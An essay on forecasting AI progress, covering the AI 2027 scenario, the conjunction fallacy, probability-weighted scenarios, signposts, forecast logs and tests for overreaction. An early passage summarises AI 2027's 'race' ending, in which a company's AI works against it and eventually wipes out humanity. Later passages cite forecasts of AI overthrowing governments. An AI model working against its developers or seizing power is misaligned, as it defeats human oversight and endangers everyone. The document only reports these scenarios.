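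AI 2027 was written one period at a time through to an ending, then the draft was discarded and the process started again. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Working at this level of detail meant thinking about how events affect one another, which a grid leaves out. In the story, for example, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, so most academics, politicians and journalists go on underestimating AI.

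*AI 2027* splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027, after OpenBrain finds signs that its newest AI is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company carries on for fear of falling behind China, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it returns to safer models and people keep control. The authors reached the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so having two endings doesn't mean they are equally likely. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

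A single storyline also leaves out every other way events could unfold. In *AI 2027*, the companies that are behind ask for regulation in July 2027 because they can't keep up, but in September 2026 it was a leading company that asked for it.

The title caused a different problem, because 2027 was the authors' modal forecast and their medians were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, one of the story's first big milestones, was 2030. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword to explain this, but in April 2026 Observer still called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment."

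The mistake also distorted reports of how the authors' forecasts had changed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and the end of 2030 by January 2026, a delay of two to three years. Newspapers that compared the scenario's 2027 with his new median made the delay look closer to four years.

The authors had made this confusion easy by putting a year in the title, calling the story their best guess and saying they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They also mixed two kinds of estimate. The story reaches its first big milestone in the year they thought most likely (the mode), but events after that move at roughly their median guess for speed. They thought the pace could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, so what happens in the story during 2027 could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The later dates are therefore neither modes nor medians, and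 the authors did warn that everything after 2026 was much less certain than what came before.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding detail to a scenario lowers its probability because two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a 90% chance that an American company builds it first if it does, and a 25% chance that China then steals it within months. The scenario with all three events has a 9% chance (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.25).

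People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of its parts. At a congress of forecasters in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break were together. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although the break alone has to be at least as likely. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. A reader of *AI 2027* could make the same error, because the theft of a model in the story helps explain why Washington takes AI so seriously.

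Sarma and colleagues report that defenders of detailed scenarios think specific milestones force critics to name the step they find implausible, while sceptics answer that a scenario can be implausible even when each of its steps is plausible.

The sceptics are right about the arithmetic, but they can misuse it by dividing an event into ten steps, giving each a 70% chance, and concluding that the event has a 3% chance. That figure is too low if each step makes the next more likely, or if the event can happen in other ways. For instance, a company that has automated coding may find it easier to automate research. In the example above, automated research doesn't depend on a theft, so the 9% applies only to the full story, and the milestone still has a 40% chance. A forecaster can avoid both errors by stating the core of a scenario in a sentence or two, giving only that core a probability, and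 treating the rest as illustration.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Climate researchers argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios long before AI forecasters did. In 2001 Stephen Schneider complained that the IPCC had published emissions scenarios without saying how likely each one was, which left policymakers to guess. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science come from repeated experiments, and that nobody can estimate the odds of a century of social choices that way.

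The Government Office for Science doesn't estimate likelihoods either. It sees its scenarios as a tool for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the range of possible outcomes and more data or calculation won't resolve the uncertainty. Its scenarios also overlap. The real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't add up to 1. And officials who see numbers might plan for the most likely scenario and forget the others.

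Publishing a probability can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about how fast computer chips improve. Chip companies adopted it as a schedule, and those that missed it fell behind, so it became partly self-fulfilling. Publishing a high probability of runaway AI progress might similarly attract money that makes it more likely, or frighten governments into preventing it.

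The best argument for giving scenarios probabilities is that readers otherwise assign their own. Many climate researchers came to treat the highest-emissions scenario as business as usual, and in 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters were still explaining that it had become unlikely. Readers of *AI 2027* similarly took its title for a forecast. Calling four scenarios "plausible" doesn't prevent this, since readers interpret such words very differently. An organisation that divides a fixed budget among five scenarios also weights them, even if it never writes the weights down.

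Overlap is the easiest of these problems to fix. If the forecaster defines each scenario by its answers to questions that somebody can check later, exactly one scenario will come true, and she can give each a probability. The probabilities will still be rough opinions, but other people can disagree with them precisely and score them afterwards.

### Four scenarios for 2027

The following example starts from the evidence at the end of November 2026 and runs to the end of 2027. All its probabilities are invented. It uses three questions:

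- Does AI-driven acceleration continue? Yes, if in the second half of 2027 the leading company's models improve at least three times as fast as Anthropic's did from March 2024 to October 2025, the baseline METR used.
- If not, does a bottleneck bind? Yes, if the pace falls below 1.5 times that baseline.
- Do companies or governments slow development? Yes, if at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stop training their strongest models for three months or more, by choice or because a government makes them.

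The forecaster answers the first two questions assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. She thinks there is a 40% chance that acceleration continues and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance that a bottleneck limits progress. She then answers the third question separately for each case, because a deliberate slowdown is more likely if progress is alarming and less necessary if it has stalled.

| Pace if nobody slows it on purpose | Chance | Chance that someone slows it | Not slowed | Slowed |
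|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 40% | 35% | 26% | 14% |
| Stays near double | 30% | 20% | 24% | 6% |
| Falls back | 30% | 10% | 27% | 3% |

The three "not slowed" results are separate scenarios, and the "slowed" results together make a fourth, with a probability of 23%. The four add up to 100%. If she had used 23% in every row, ignoring the link between progress and fear, the fastest scenario would have come out at 31% instead of 26%.

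**Compounding (26%).** Models take over more of the research, including the choice of experiments, so the next model arrives sooner and takes over still more. By autumn, people mostly supervise. METR looked for a major bottleneck and did not find one, which supports this scenario. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has also risen rapidly to 26%, and Anthropic now treats its threshold for acceleration as reached.

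In the **double pace** scenario (24%), AI speeds up the work it already does, but people still choose the experiments and interpret the results, so human work limits the overall pace. Anthropic's staff described AI mainly as an assistant, and the company considered its Model 2 a smaller jump than the previous one.

**Bottleneck (27%).** Companies can't keep shifting computing power towards experiments and reinforcement learning, and AI proposes more experiments than the available chips can run. Each improvement takes more resources than the last. Tadepalli's objections, Naam's charts and METR's lower estimate of 1.4 when it included other companies' models all support this scenario. Data could also become scarce. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the high-quality public text written by people sometime between 2026 and 2032.

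**Brake (23%).** An accident or a frightening test result leads one company to stop training. It would lose its lead by stopping alone, so it presses its rivals and governments to join, and at least one rival does. Anthropic's postponed training run and Amodei's call for coordination support this scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July report that urged the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. OpenAI's slower release of Astra is weaker support, because a company can hold back a product while it keeps training stronger models. The heads of Meta and Nvidia oppose a slowdown.

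The forecaster can also use these scenarios to forecast a milestone. If she gives a superhuman AI researcher an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 under Compounding, 25% under Double pace, 3% under Bottleneck and 10% under Brake, its overall chance is about 30%. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown and think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027. On the same assumption, her forecast is 36%. To raise that to even 60%, she would have to give Compounding about 70% of the probability that she doesn't assign to Brake, rather than her present 34%. If they would accept her other numbers, they disagree with her about how likely Compounding is.

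### Dated signposts

A useful signpost is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Anthropic will probably release a new model in the first half of 2027 in most of these scenarios, so a release would be a poor signpost. The signposts below distinguish better between the scenarios.

| Scenario | Signpost | By |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Anthropic reports that Claude leads at least half of its AI research | 30 June 2027 |
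| | Outside evaluators find that a second company's pace has also doubled | 30 June 2027 |
| Double pace | Claude's share has grown but is still below half | 30 June 2027 |
| | Outside evaluators again put Anthropic at about twice its old pace | 30 September 2027 |
| Bottleneck | The top score on Epoch AI's index rises less than half as much as in the previous six months | 30 June 2027 |
| | A much more expensive training run brings little gain on unfamiliar tasks | 30 September 2027 |
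| | A leading company cuts its planned spending on computing power | 31 December 2027 |
| Brake | Anthropic still hasn't begun the run it moved to January, and gives safety as the reason | 28 February 2027 |
| | A second company stops training, not just a release, for at least a month | 30 June 2027 |
| | The United States and China agree on limits and a way to check them | 31 December 2027 |

The forecaster can estimate in advance how much a signpost would change her forecast. Suppose the chance that Claude leads half of Anthropic's research by the end of June is 75% under Compounding, 30% under Double pace, 5% under Bottleneck and 15% under Brake. If it does, the probability of Compounding rises from 26% to 62%. If it doesn't, Compounding falls to about 9%, and Bottleneck becomes the most likely scenario at 37%.

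Several of these signposts depend on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic could change its definition of "leads" or stop reporting the figure, so the forecaster should note the present definition and record a missing figure as missing, not as a "no". A delay is also ambiguous, because Anthropic might postpone its run again over a technical problem that it would rather describe as caution. That would be evidence for Bottleneck instead of Brake. Confirmation from evaluators inside the company would help distinguish the two scenarios.

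Once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, or can complete software projects that take several weeks on its own, Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking any plan that assumes a long wait for AGI. But they advise against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and no single result changed policy much. People argue about what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

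Signposts can also come too late. In *AI 2027*, AI's effect on research grows from a factor of three to a factor of 25 between January and August. At a similar pace, a September signpost would come after the events it was meant to predict. Both signposts for Compounding therefore fall in the first half of the year, and the forecaster would do well to look for monthly figures that could show the same thing by March.

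## Revising forecasts over months and years

A forecast goes out of date even if nothing surprising happens. The invented distribution with a median in 2031 gave the milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2027. If 2027 ends without it, the forecaster has to spread that 8% over the other outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. The chance of arrival by the end of 2028 then falls from 24% to 17% (16/92), and the median moves from autumn 2031 to mid-2032. A forecaster who still says 24% at the start of 2028 has either seen evidence that the milestone is closer or failed to update. If 2028 also passes without the milestone, the median moves to early 2034.

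### Keeping a log

A forecaster can track such changes in a log. Each entry gives the date, the exact question with its deadline and conditions, the new probability, and the reason it differs from the last one. The main kinds of reason are a new measurement, something a researcher said, a change of model or definition, and the passage of time. If several apply, the forecaster can estimate how much of the change is due to each. The log below is an invented example for the question of whether a certain milestone will arrive by a fixed date.

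| Review | Probability | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| March, scheduled | 20% | First entry |
| June, scheduled | 35% | Staff at two laboratories describe a big jump (+10 points); benchmark scores rise faster (+5) |
| September, scheduled | 25% | The new models come out, and outside tests find an ordinary gain (−10) |
| November, early | 50% | Outside evaluators report that research has sped up (+25) |

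A forecaster who decides to reword a question should answer the old and new versions on the same day. The difference between the two answers is the effect of the new wording, and any other change from the earlier forecast reflects a change of opinion.

Reviews every three months suit a field that moves this fast. Without a schedule, people tend to revisit a forecast only after exciting news and don't account for the quiet months. The forecaster should also name a few events that will trigger an early review, and she can use the signposts chosen for scenarios. She may well leave the number unchanged after an early review.

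In April 2026 the AI Futures Project said it tentatively planned quarterly updates. The second-quarter update slipped to August because the group was busy with other publications. The next one, labelled "Q3.5", came out on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published enough of their past forecasts to show how their views changed over several years. Most of the change in Kokotajlo's median for AGI came before he had any inside access. In 2018 his median was around 2070, inferred from the 30% chance he gave of AGI by 2040. It was 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November, though the November figure was for a "point of no return". When he joined OpenAI in 2022 his median was 2029, and by December it was 2027.

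Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, partly because he discounted the dates given by people who work on AI safety, assuming that those who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field. He moved to 2050 in July 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and to 2032 by the end of 2024. Correcting for this selection was sensible in principle, but he seems to have corrected far too much.

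The next table covers the period since *AI 2027*. AGI here means top-expert-dominating AI, and the automated coder is an easier milestone.

| Forecast made | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
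| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The group has never divided these changes into percentages by cause, but its stated reasons allow a rough division.

Lifland's move from 2031 to 2035 came mostly from modelling. He attributed the July step to corrections in the group's timelines model and to METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. The November step came from early results of a new model. Kokotajlo relied more on his observation that events were running somewhat behind the scenario. He had also talked with Ryan Greenblatt, who had just moved his forecast later, so their revisions that August aren't independent. Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo cited statements from laboratory staff as a reason.

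Measurements account for most of the group's April 2026 revision. AI had improved at long programming tasks faster than the group expected, METR's time horizons had kept growing quickly, and Anthropic's coding product had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. The group also noted that some company researchers it respects still expected automated research sooner than it did, and said so in private as well as in public. It said it put little weight on such claims because many other researchers expect later dates, but it gave a good reason not to ignore them. If nobody at the companies thought they could build an automated coder by 2029, that would be strong evidence against it, so the fact that some people there do think so is some evidence for it.

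In August the AI Futures Project rebuilt much of its method, but its dates moved only slightly earlier. The old model predicted when an automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, although nobody knew what horizon would correspond to one. The new version added a method based on revenue and another, which the group preferred, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the group admitted that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

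The group still gave laboratory staff's predictions little weight, but it now used their answers about their own productivity to help set the new model's inputs. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speedup had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo discounted this substantially, using 2 times and assuming slower growth than the surveys implied. Even so, the estimate depended on insiders' impressions, which a forecaster would miss by classing the surveys simply as "measurement".

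The definition of the forecast had changed too. Until August, some of the forecasters had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while the group's documentation implied that the dates took that possibility into account. Since then, the dates have been explicitly conditional on AI being developed as fast as is technically possible. The earlier dates in the table are therefore not strictly comparable with the later ones, and nobody can say how many months of difference the change in definition accounts for.

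In November the headline milestone was the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo's median for it had been the end of 2028, and Lifland's had been about 2030, according to a post of his that thezvi quotes. Both now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. METR's findings were the largest reason, and conditioning the model on them produced the new dates. This revision came mostly from measurement, though much of the data belonged to the company being examined.

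In April Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in mid-2028, and in November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. His forecast changed by more than the gap of about a year between those dates, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder.

### Greenblatt's revisions

Ryan Greenblatt has explained the changes to his forecasts in unusual detail. In January 2025 he gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, he lowered that chance to about 15%, and the chance by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

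Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives his reasons. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring models to an eight-hour time horizon by then. Progress had been faster than the historical average, with horizons doubling every 135 days instead of every 210, but the big jump hadn't come. Automation before 2029 would probably require models to do month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and horizons would have to double every 96 days to reach that point. He gave that about a 25% chance.

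A reader reasonably asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as strong as possible. Greenblatt's argument rested on the whole year's trend, but a year is a short period, and the next few models changed the outlook.

By March 2026 he was back at about 26%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he says that several models in a row had exceeded his expectations. He had expected AI's time horizon on programming tasks whose results are easy to check and that need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It looked about 20 times as long, because a model can write its own tests and keep trying until it passes them.

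This update is easy to misquote. Greenblatt's headline figure was "a bit below 30%", and he gave 30% for a somewhat weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave "perhaps 26%" for full automation, which is the milestone he had forecast in 2025. His answers to both versions show that four points of the apparent rise came from the definition. He also warned that his views were unstable, and that in the previous week he had moved towards later dates just by thinking more. A log should record that kind of change too, since no news caused it.

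### A crowd's medians

Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, combines many people's answers into a median for each question. In *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), Benjamin Todd reported that over four years the site's average estimate for AGI had fallen from 50 years away to five years away. Since then, some of the site's medians for AI milestones have moved later and others earlier.

To count as "weakly general" on Metaculus, a single system must pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and play an old video game called *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus's stricter question requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car. AI can transform programming without satisfying either question, and the date for weakly general AI can move later because nobody has run the required tests on one system. The median can also move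 later without anyone changing their mind, if cautious forecasters join after a burst of publicity.

### Who changed their mind in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a larger shift than most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible, a view he said he hadn't held even a couple of months before. His reasons included METR's findings, as well as three months of debating the question and watching AI advance in fields where answers are easy to check. His view therefore changed less suddenly than the date of his essay suggests.

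Lifland and his co-authors said that their model had been wrong. In February, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, had put the chance of full automation of AI research within the year at about 10%. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published the day after METR's report, she said that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Because this extrapolation is conditional, a forecast log should not record it as her new median.

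In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes Patel's summary that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arriving within a year if nobody slows down. thezvi adds that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016. If so, by November 2026 he had revised his dates far more than his picture of what would happen.

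thezvi himself made only minor changes because, he says in his post on METR's report, he had already made the major ones. Without a slowdown, he said, it would surprise him if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Anyone can claim to have updated earlier than everyone else, and a dated series of probabilities is the best way to check.

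The forecasts of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, stayed far from the others'. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), recorded with Kokotajlo, he put the chance that AI will rapidly improve itself within three years, on a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data, at 10 to 20%. He thought the evidence was too weak to say more. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040, so inside access to a frontier laboratory doesn't always lead researchers to forecast early dates.

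Both men's claims need careful logging. Patel says in his introduction that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but in the conversation Kokotajlo says that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not that year and that things will probably accelerate a lot afterwards. Erdil also made predictions that people can check soon. He expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam, and AI-controlled robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

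News sites also add a selection effect, because they are more likely to report an expert's dramatic change of mind than a move from 15% to 18%. Two weeks after METR's report, the military news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), under a headline about experts who think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

### A test for overreaction

With so many people changing their forecasts at once, it would be useful to know whether they changed them too much. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test based on the idea that information should, on average, make people more certain. Someone whose probability keeps swinging but never gets closer to 0 or 100% is probably reacting to noise.

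The test compares two quantities for one yes-or-no event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty. For a rational forecaster,

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

Suppose a forecaster at 50% is about to read a report that is equally likely to move her to 80% or 20%. Either way, her forecast changes by 0.3, so movement is 0.09. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also a change of 0.09.

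The equality holds generally because a rational forecaster can't expect her own probability to rise or fall. If she expected it to rise next month, she should raise it today. Let p be today's probability and q be next month's, so the expected value of q is p. The expected squared change is then the expected value of q² minus p². Uncertainty is p − p² today and q − q² next month. Its expected fall is also the expected value of q² minus p², because p and the expected value of q cancel. Adding up these steps gives the result for a whole series.

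The invented log went 20%, 35%, 25%, 50%:

- movement: 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.25² = 0.095
- fall in uncertainty: 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09
- excess movement: 0.095 − (−0.09) = 0.185

The forecaster's estimate moved a lot, and she ended less certain than she began. Learning the outcome won't change the excess of movement over uncertainty reduction here, because the final step from 50% adds 0.25 to movement and removes 0.25 of uncertainty whether or not the event happens.

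Still, one series proves little, because a rational forecaster can also get a large excess. Suppose she starts at 10%, with a 20% chance of news that raises her forecast to 50% and an 80% chance of news that lowers it to 0. If it rises, her excess is 0.32, and if it falls, her excess is −0.08. The average is zero (0.2 × 0.32 − 0.8 × 0.08), but one such forecaster in five will seem to have badly overreacted.

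This luck averages out over many series. With 100 independent forecasts of this kind, the average excess would typically fall within about 0.016 of zero, so an average of 0.185 would be very hard to explain by chance. Augenblick and Rabin therefore applied their test to large sets of forecasts by individuals, algorithms and markets.

Independent revisions are hard to find in AI forecasting. Lifland, Kokotajlo, Patel and Cotra all responded to the same METR report in November, so their revisions are nearly a single observation. Selecting the forecasters who changed their forecasts most would also bias the result. A better sample would be every question that one forecaster has answered over several years, on subjects as different as chip exports, benchmark scores and revenue.

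The test also needs a probability for a fixed event with a fixed definition, so it can't use a series of medians. Greenblatt's figures for full automation by the start of 2029 qualify: 25%, 15% and 26%. His movement is 0.022 and his uncertainty rose by 0.005, so the excess is 0.027, which is small. Using 30%, the figure for the weaker milestone, as the last value would double the excess to 0.055.

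A positive average excess can come from bad starting forecasts as well as from jumpiness. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of a set of events and 40% of them happen, her average excess is 0.24 even if she never changes a forecast until she learns the outcome. Forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks so badly that someone using this test might conclude they overreacted when their mistake was starting too low.

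### Faults that show up in a log

Forecasters who drift with the news make many changes to their forecasts and then reverse them. The reasons they write down are often other people's opinions or reports of something they already knew. A reversal can still be reasonable. Tadepalli reversed his view of METR's findings within weeks, but he gave specific objections.

Failure to update is harder to detect, and Augenblick and Rabin's test can miss it. A forecaster who gives every event a 20% chance until the day it resolves will show no excess movement on average if a fifth of the events happen. A reader can still spot the problem in her log, because the chance of arrival by a fixed date should normally shrink as the date approaches and nothing happens. If her forecast is still 20% a week before the deadline, she probably isn't reviewing it. Her Brier score will also be worse than that of people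 who used the evidence.

Changing a forecast's definition can hide a wrong prediction or make it look as if the forecaster changed her mind when she didn't. A forecaster who predicted AGI by 2027 might say in 2028 that she only meant AI that is very good at programming. The original wording in the log settles whether that was her definition. Sometimes a definition has to change, as when the AI Futures Project stated which conditions its dates assumed. Forecasts made on the same day under the old and new definitions then show how much the change affected the answer.

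The last fault is always forecasting the event the same number of years away, so that AGI is five years off in 2026 and still five years off in 2030. A forecaster can detect this by subtracting the date of each entry from its median. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was a little over three years away. By January 2026 it was almost five years away, and in April 2026 it was a little over three again. The distance was about the same after a year, but it had risen and fallen for stated reasons, and by November it had shrunk sharply.

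A forecast that always puts AGI the same number of years away can be rational. If a researcher thinks AGI depends on an unpredictable discovery with a 10% chance of happening each year, her median forecast will stay about six and a half years away until the discovery happens. But she can't also claim to base that forecast on a trend in benchmarks or automation, because if the trend stays on schedule, the date should get one year closer every year.

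## Deciding and speaking when nobody knows

People often have to act on forecasts long before anyone can score them. A ministry writing next year's budget can't wait until 2030 to learn which forecasters were right. With AI it also faces deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on how to model the situation, how likely each outcome is, or which outcomes are possible. Roulette doesn't involve deep uncertainty, because everyone agrees on the odds even though nobody knows where the ball will land.

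AI experts disagree even about how to interpret current developments. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes two views of researchers' growing use of AI. Some observers see the start of a feedback loop in which AI improves itself, while others compare the change to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

### Doubt within experts and between them

Forecasts vary partly because each expert is unsure and partly because experts disagree with one another. The Forecasting Research Institute measured the two separately in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. For example, it asked experts what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2030. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, and the median forecast for 2030 was 20%. A typical expert saw a 50% chance that the true figure would fall between 8% and 35%. The middle half of the experts'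 best guesses ran from 10% to 40%, so the disagreement among experts was about as large as a typical expert's own uncertainty.

Across all the questions that let experts express doubt, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. Someone who knew which expert to trust would therefore still face about half the variation, on average. Choosing experts by profession wouldn't help much. Of the institute's 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when about 20 would be expected to by chance.

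New evidence doesn't always bring experts closer to agreement. In November 2026, the month of METR's report on Anthropic, OpenAI published richer data about its own models. On a measure similar to METR's, it found only a small increase in the pace of progress, according to Mother Jones. The same article quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones called this view an outlier because most people who fear such a disaster think it is more likely a few years away.

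Forecasters can extend the same trend line and arrive at very different dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how far METR's time horizon will grow faster than exponentially as AI development scales up, and that this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions".

### What 22 authors could agree on

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They concluded that an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that would compress years of AI progress into months or less, could happen. They called the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and said that AI had not yet made research productive enough to set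 one off.

Much of their argument depends on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when research effort doubles once. After full automation, better software also means more research effort, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. In the paper's simplest model,

growth rate of software quality = c × A^(λ − β)

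where A is the quality of the software, λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, c is a constant, and r is λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If it is below 1, each takes longer.

Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

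However, two of the three 90% intervals for r include values below 1. If r were 0.73, the low end of one of them, and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last. The ninth doubling would then take about 21 months, compared with two weeks under the central estimate.

The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. Chan and colleagues point out that the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true r could be higher. The calculation also assumes that companies have enough computing power for experiments, and the paper describes the evidence on that as mixed.

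The word "could" in the paper's conclusion covers a wide range of opinions. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He called this a reluctant view and said he didn't know how to wrap his head around it. A joint paper contains only what everyone will sign, so some of his co-authors may give much lower numbers. A forecaster shouldn't count the paper as 22 predictions of an intelligence explosion, or take its cautious wording as proof that all 22 authors are doubtful.

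### Why building AI may not teach people to date it

It seems natural to ask the people who build AI when the next big advance will come. In 2009 the psychologists Kahneman, who helped name the conjunction fallacy, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make good decisions in seconds, agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition. As *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarises them, the environment has to be regular enough for people to learn its patterns, and the expert needs long practice with feedback.

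An engineer who trains models meets both conditions for some questions. She tries a change, sees within hours or days whether it helped, and does this hundreds of times. Her hunch that a training run is going wrong is probably worth a lot. Her feeling that human-level AI will arrive in 2029 is probably worth less, because nobody has seen it arrive and she has had no chance to learn what the years before it look like. The pace of progress has also changed several times, for example when reasoning models appeared.

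Many questions fall in between. A laboratory releases several models a year, so its staff regularly learn whether they predicted the next model's scores correctly. They might become good at this, and a forecaster could reasonably trust their predictions about the next six months more than their predictions about the 2030s.

Insiders can fairly reply that extending a trend in internal data is a calculation, not an intuition. Outsiders should judge it by the data and the assumptions. Goldfarb and colleagues similarly think expert knowledge becomes most reliable when people turn it into explicit procedures, because decades of research have found that simple rules often beat experts' unaided judgement. It is therefore more useful to ask an engineer which tasks AI still can't do, and how quickly that list is shrinking, than to ask her what year AGI will arrive.

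### The dispute over numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A probability can come from past cases, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate the path of an asteroid. Estimates of AI extinction have neither basis, so they rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think putting a number on that judgement makes it look more solid than it is.

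Engineers have previously estimated the chances of disasters that had little precedent. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a catastrophic reactor accident down into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. But Jackson and colleagues explain that this method works only if people can say in advance how a system might fail, which is a poor assumption for language models that do open-ended work.

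Forecasters answer that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a measure that would prevent $20 billion of damage in a disaster. If it declines because it thinks the disaster too unlikely, it is acting as if the chance were below 5%. Stating that figure lets others challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still object that an implied probability isn't knowledge, and that a government may have other reasons to decline.

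The other reply, that people can score stated probabilities, is a good argument for near-term questions. Less than three weeks after LEAP began asking experts to forecast METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, METR published a result that nearly matched their median forecast, which showed that the forecast was probably too low.

Scoring forecasts of a single catastrophe is nearly useless. If one person gives it a 0.5% chance, another gives it 5%, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.000025 and 0.0025. Both look excellent, although the two people might want very different policies.

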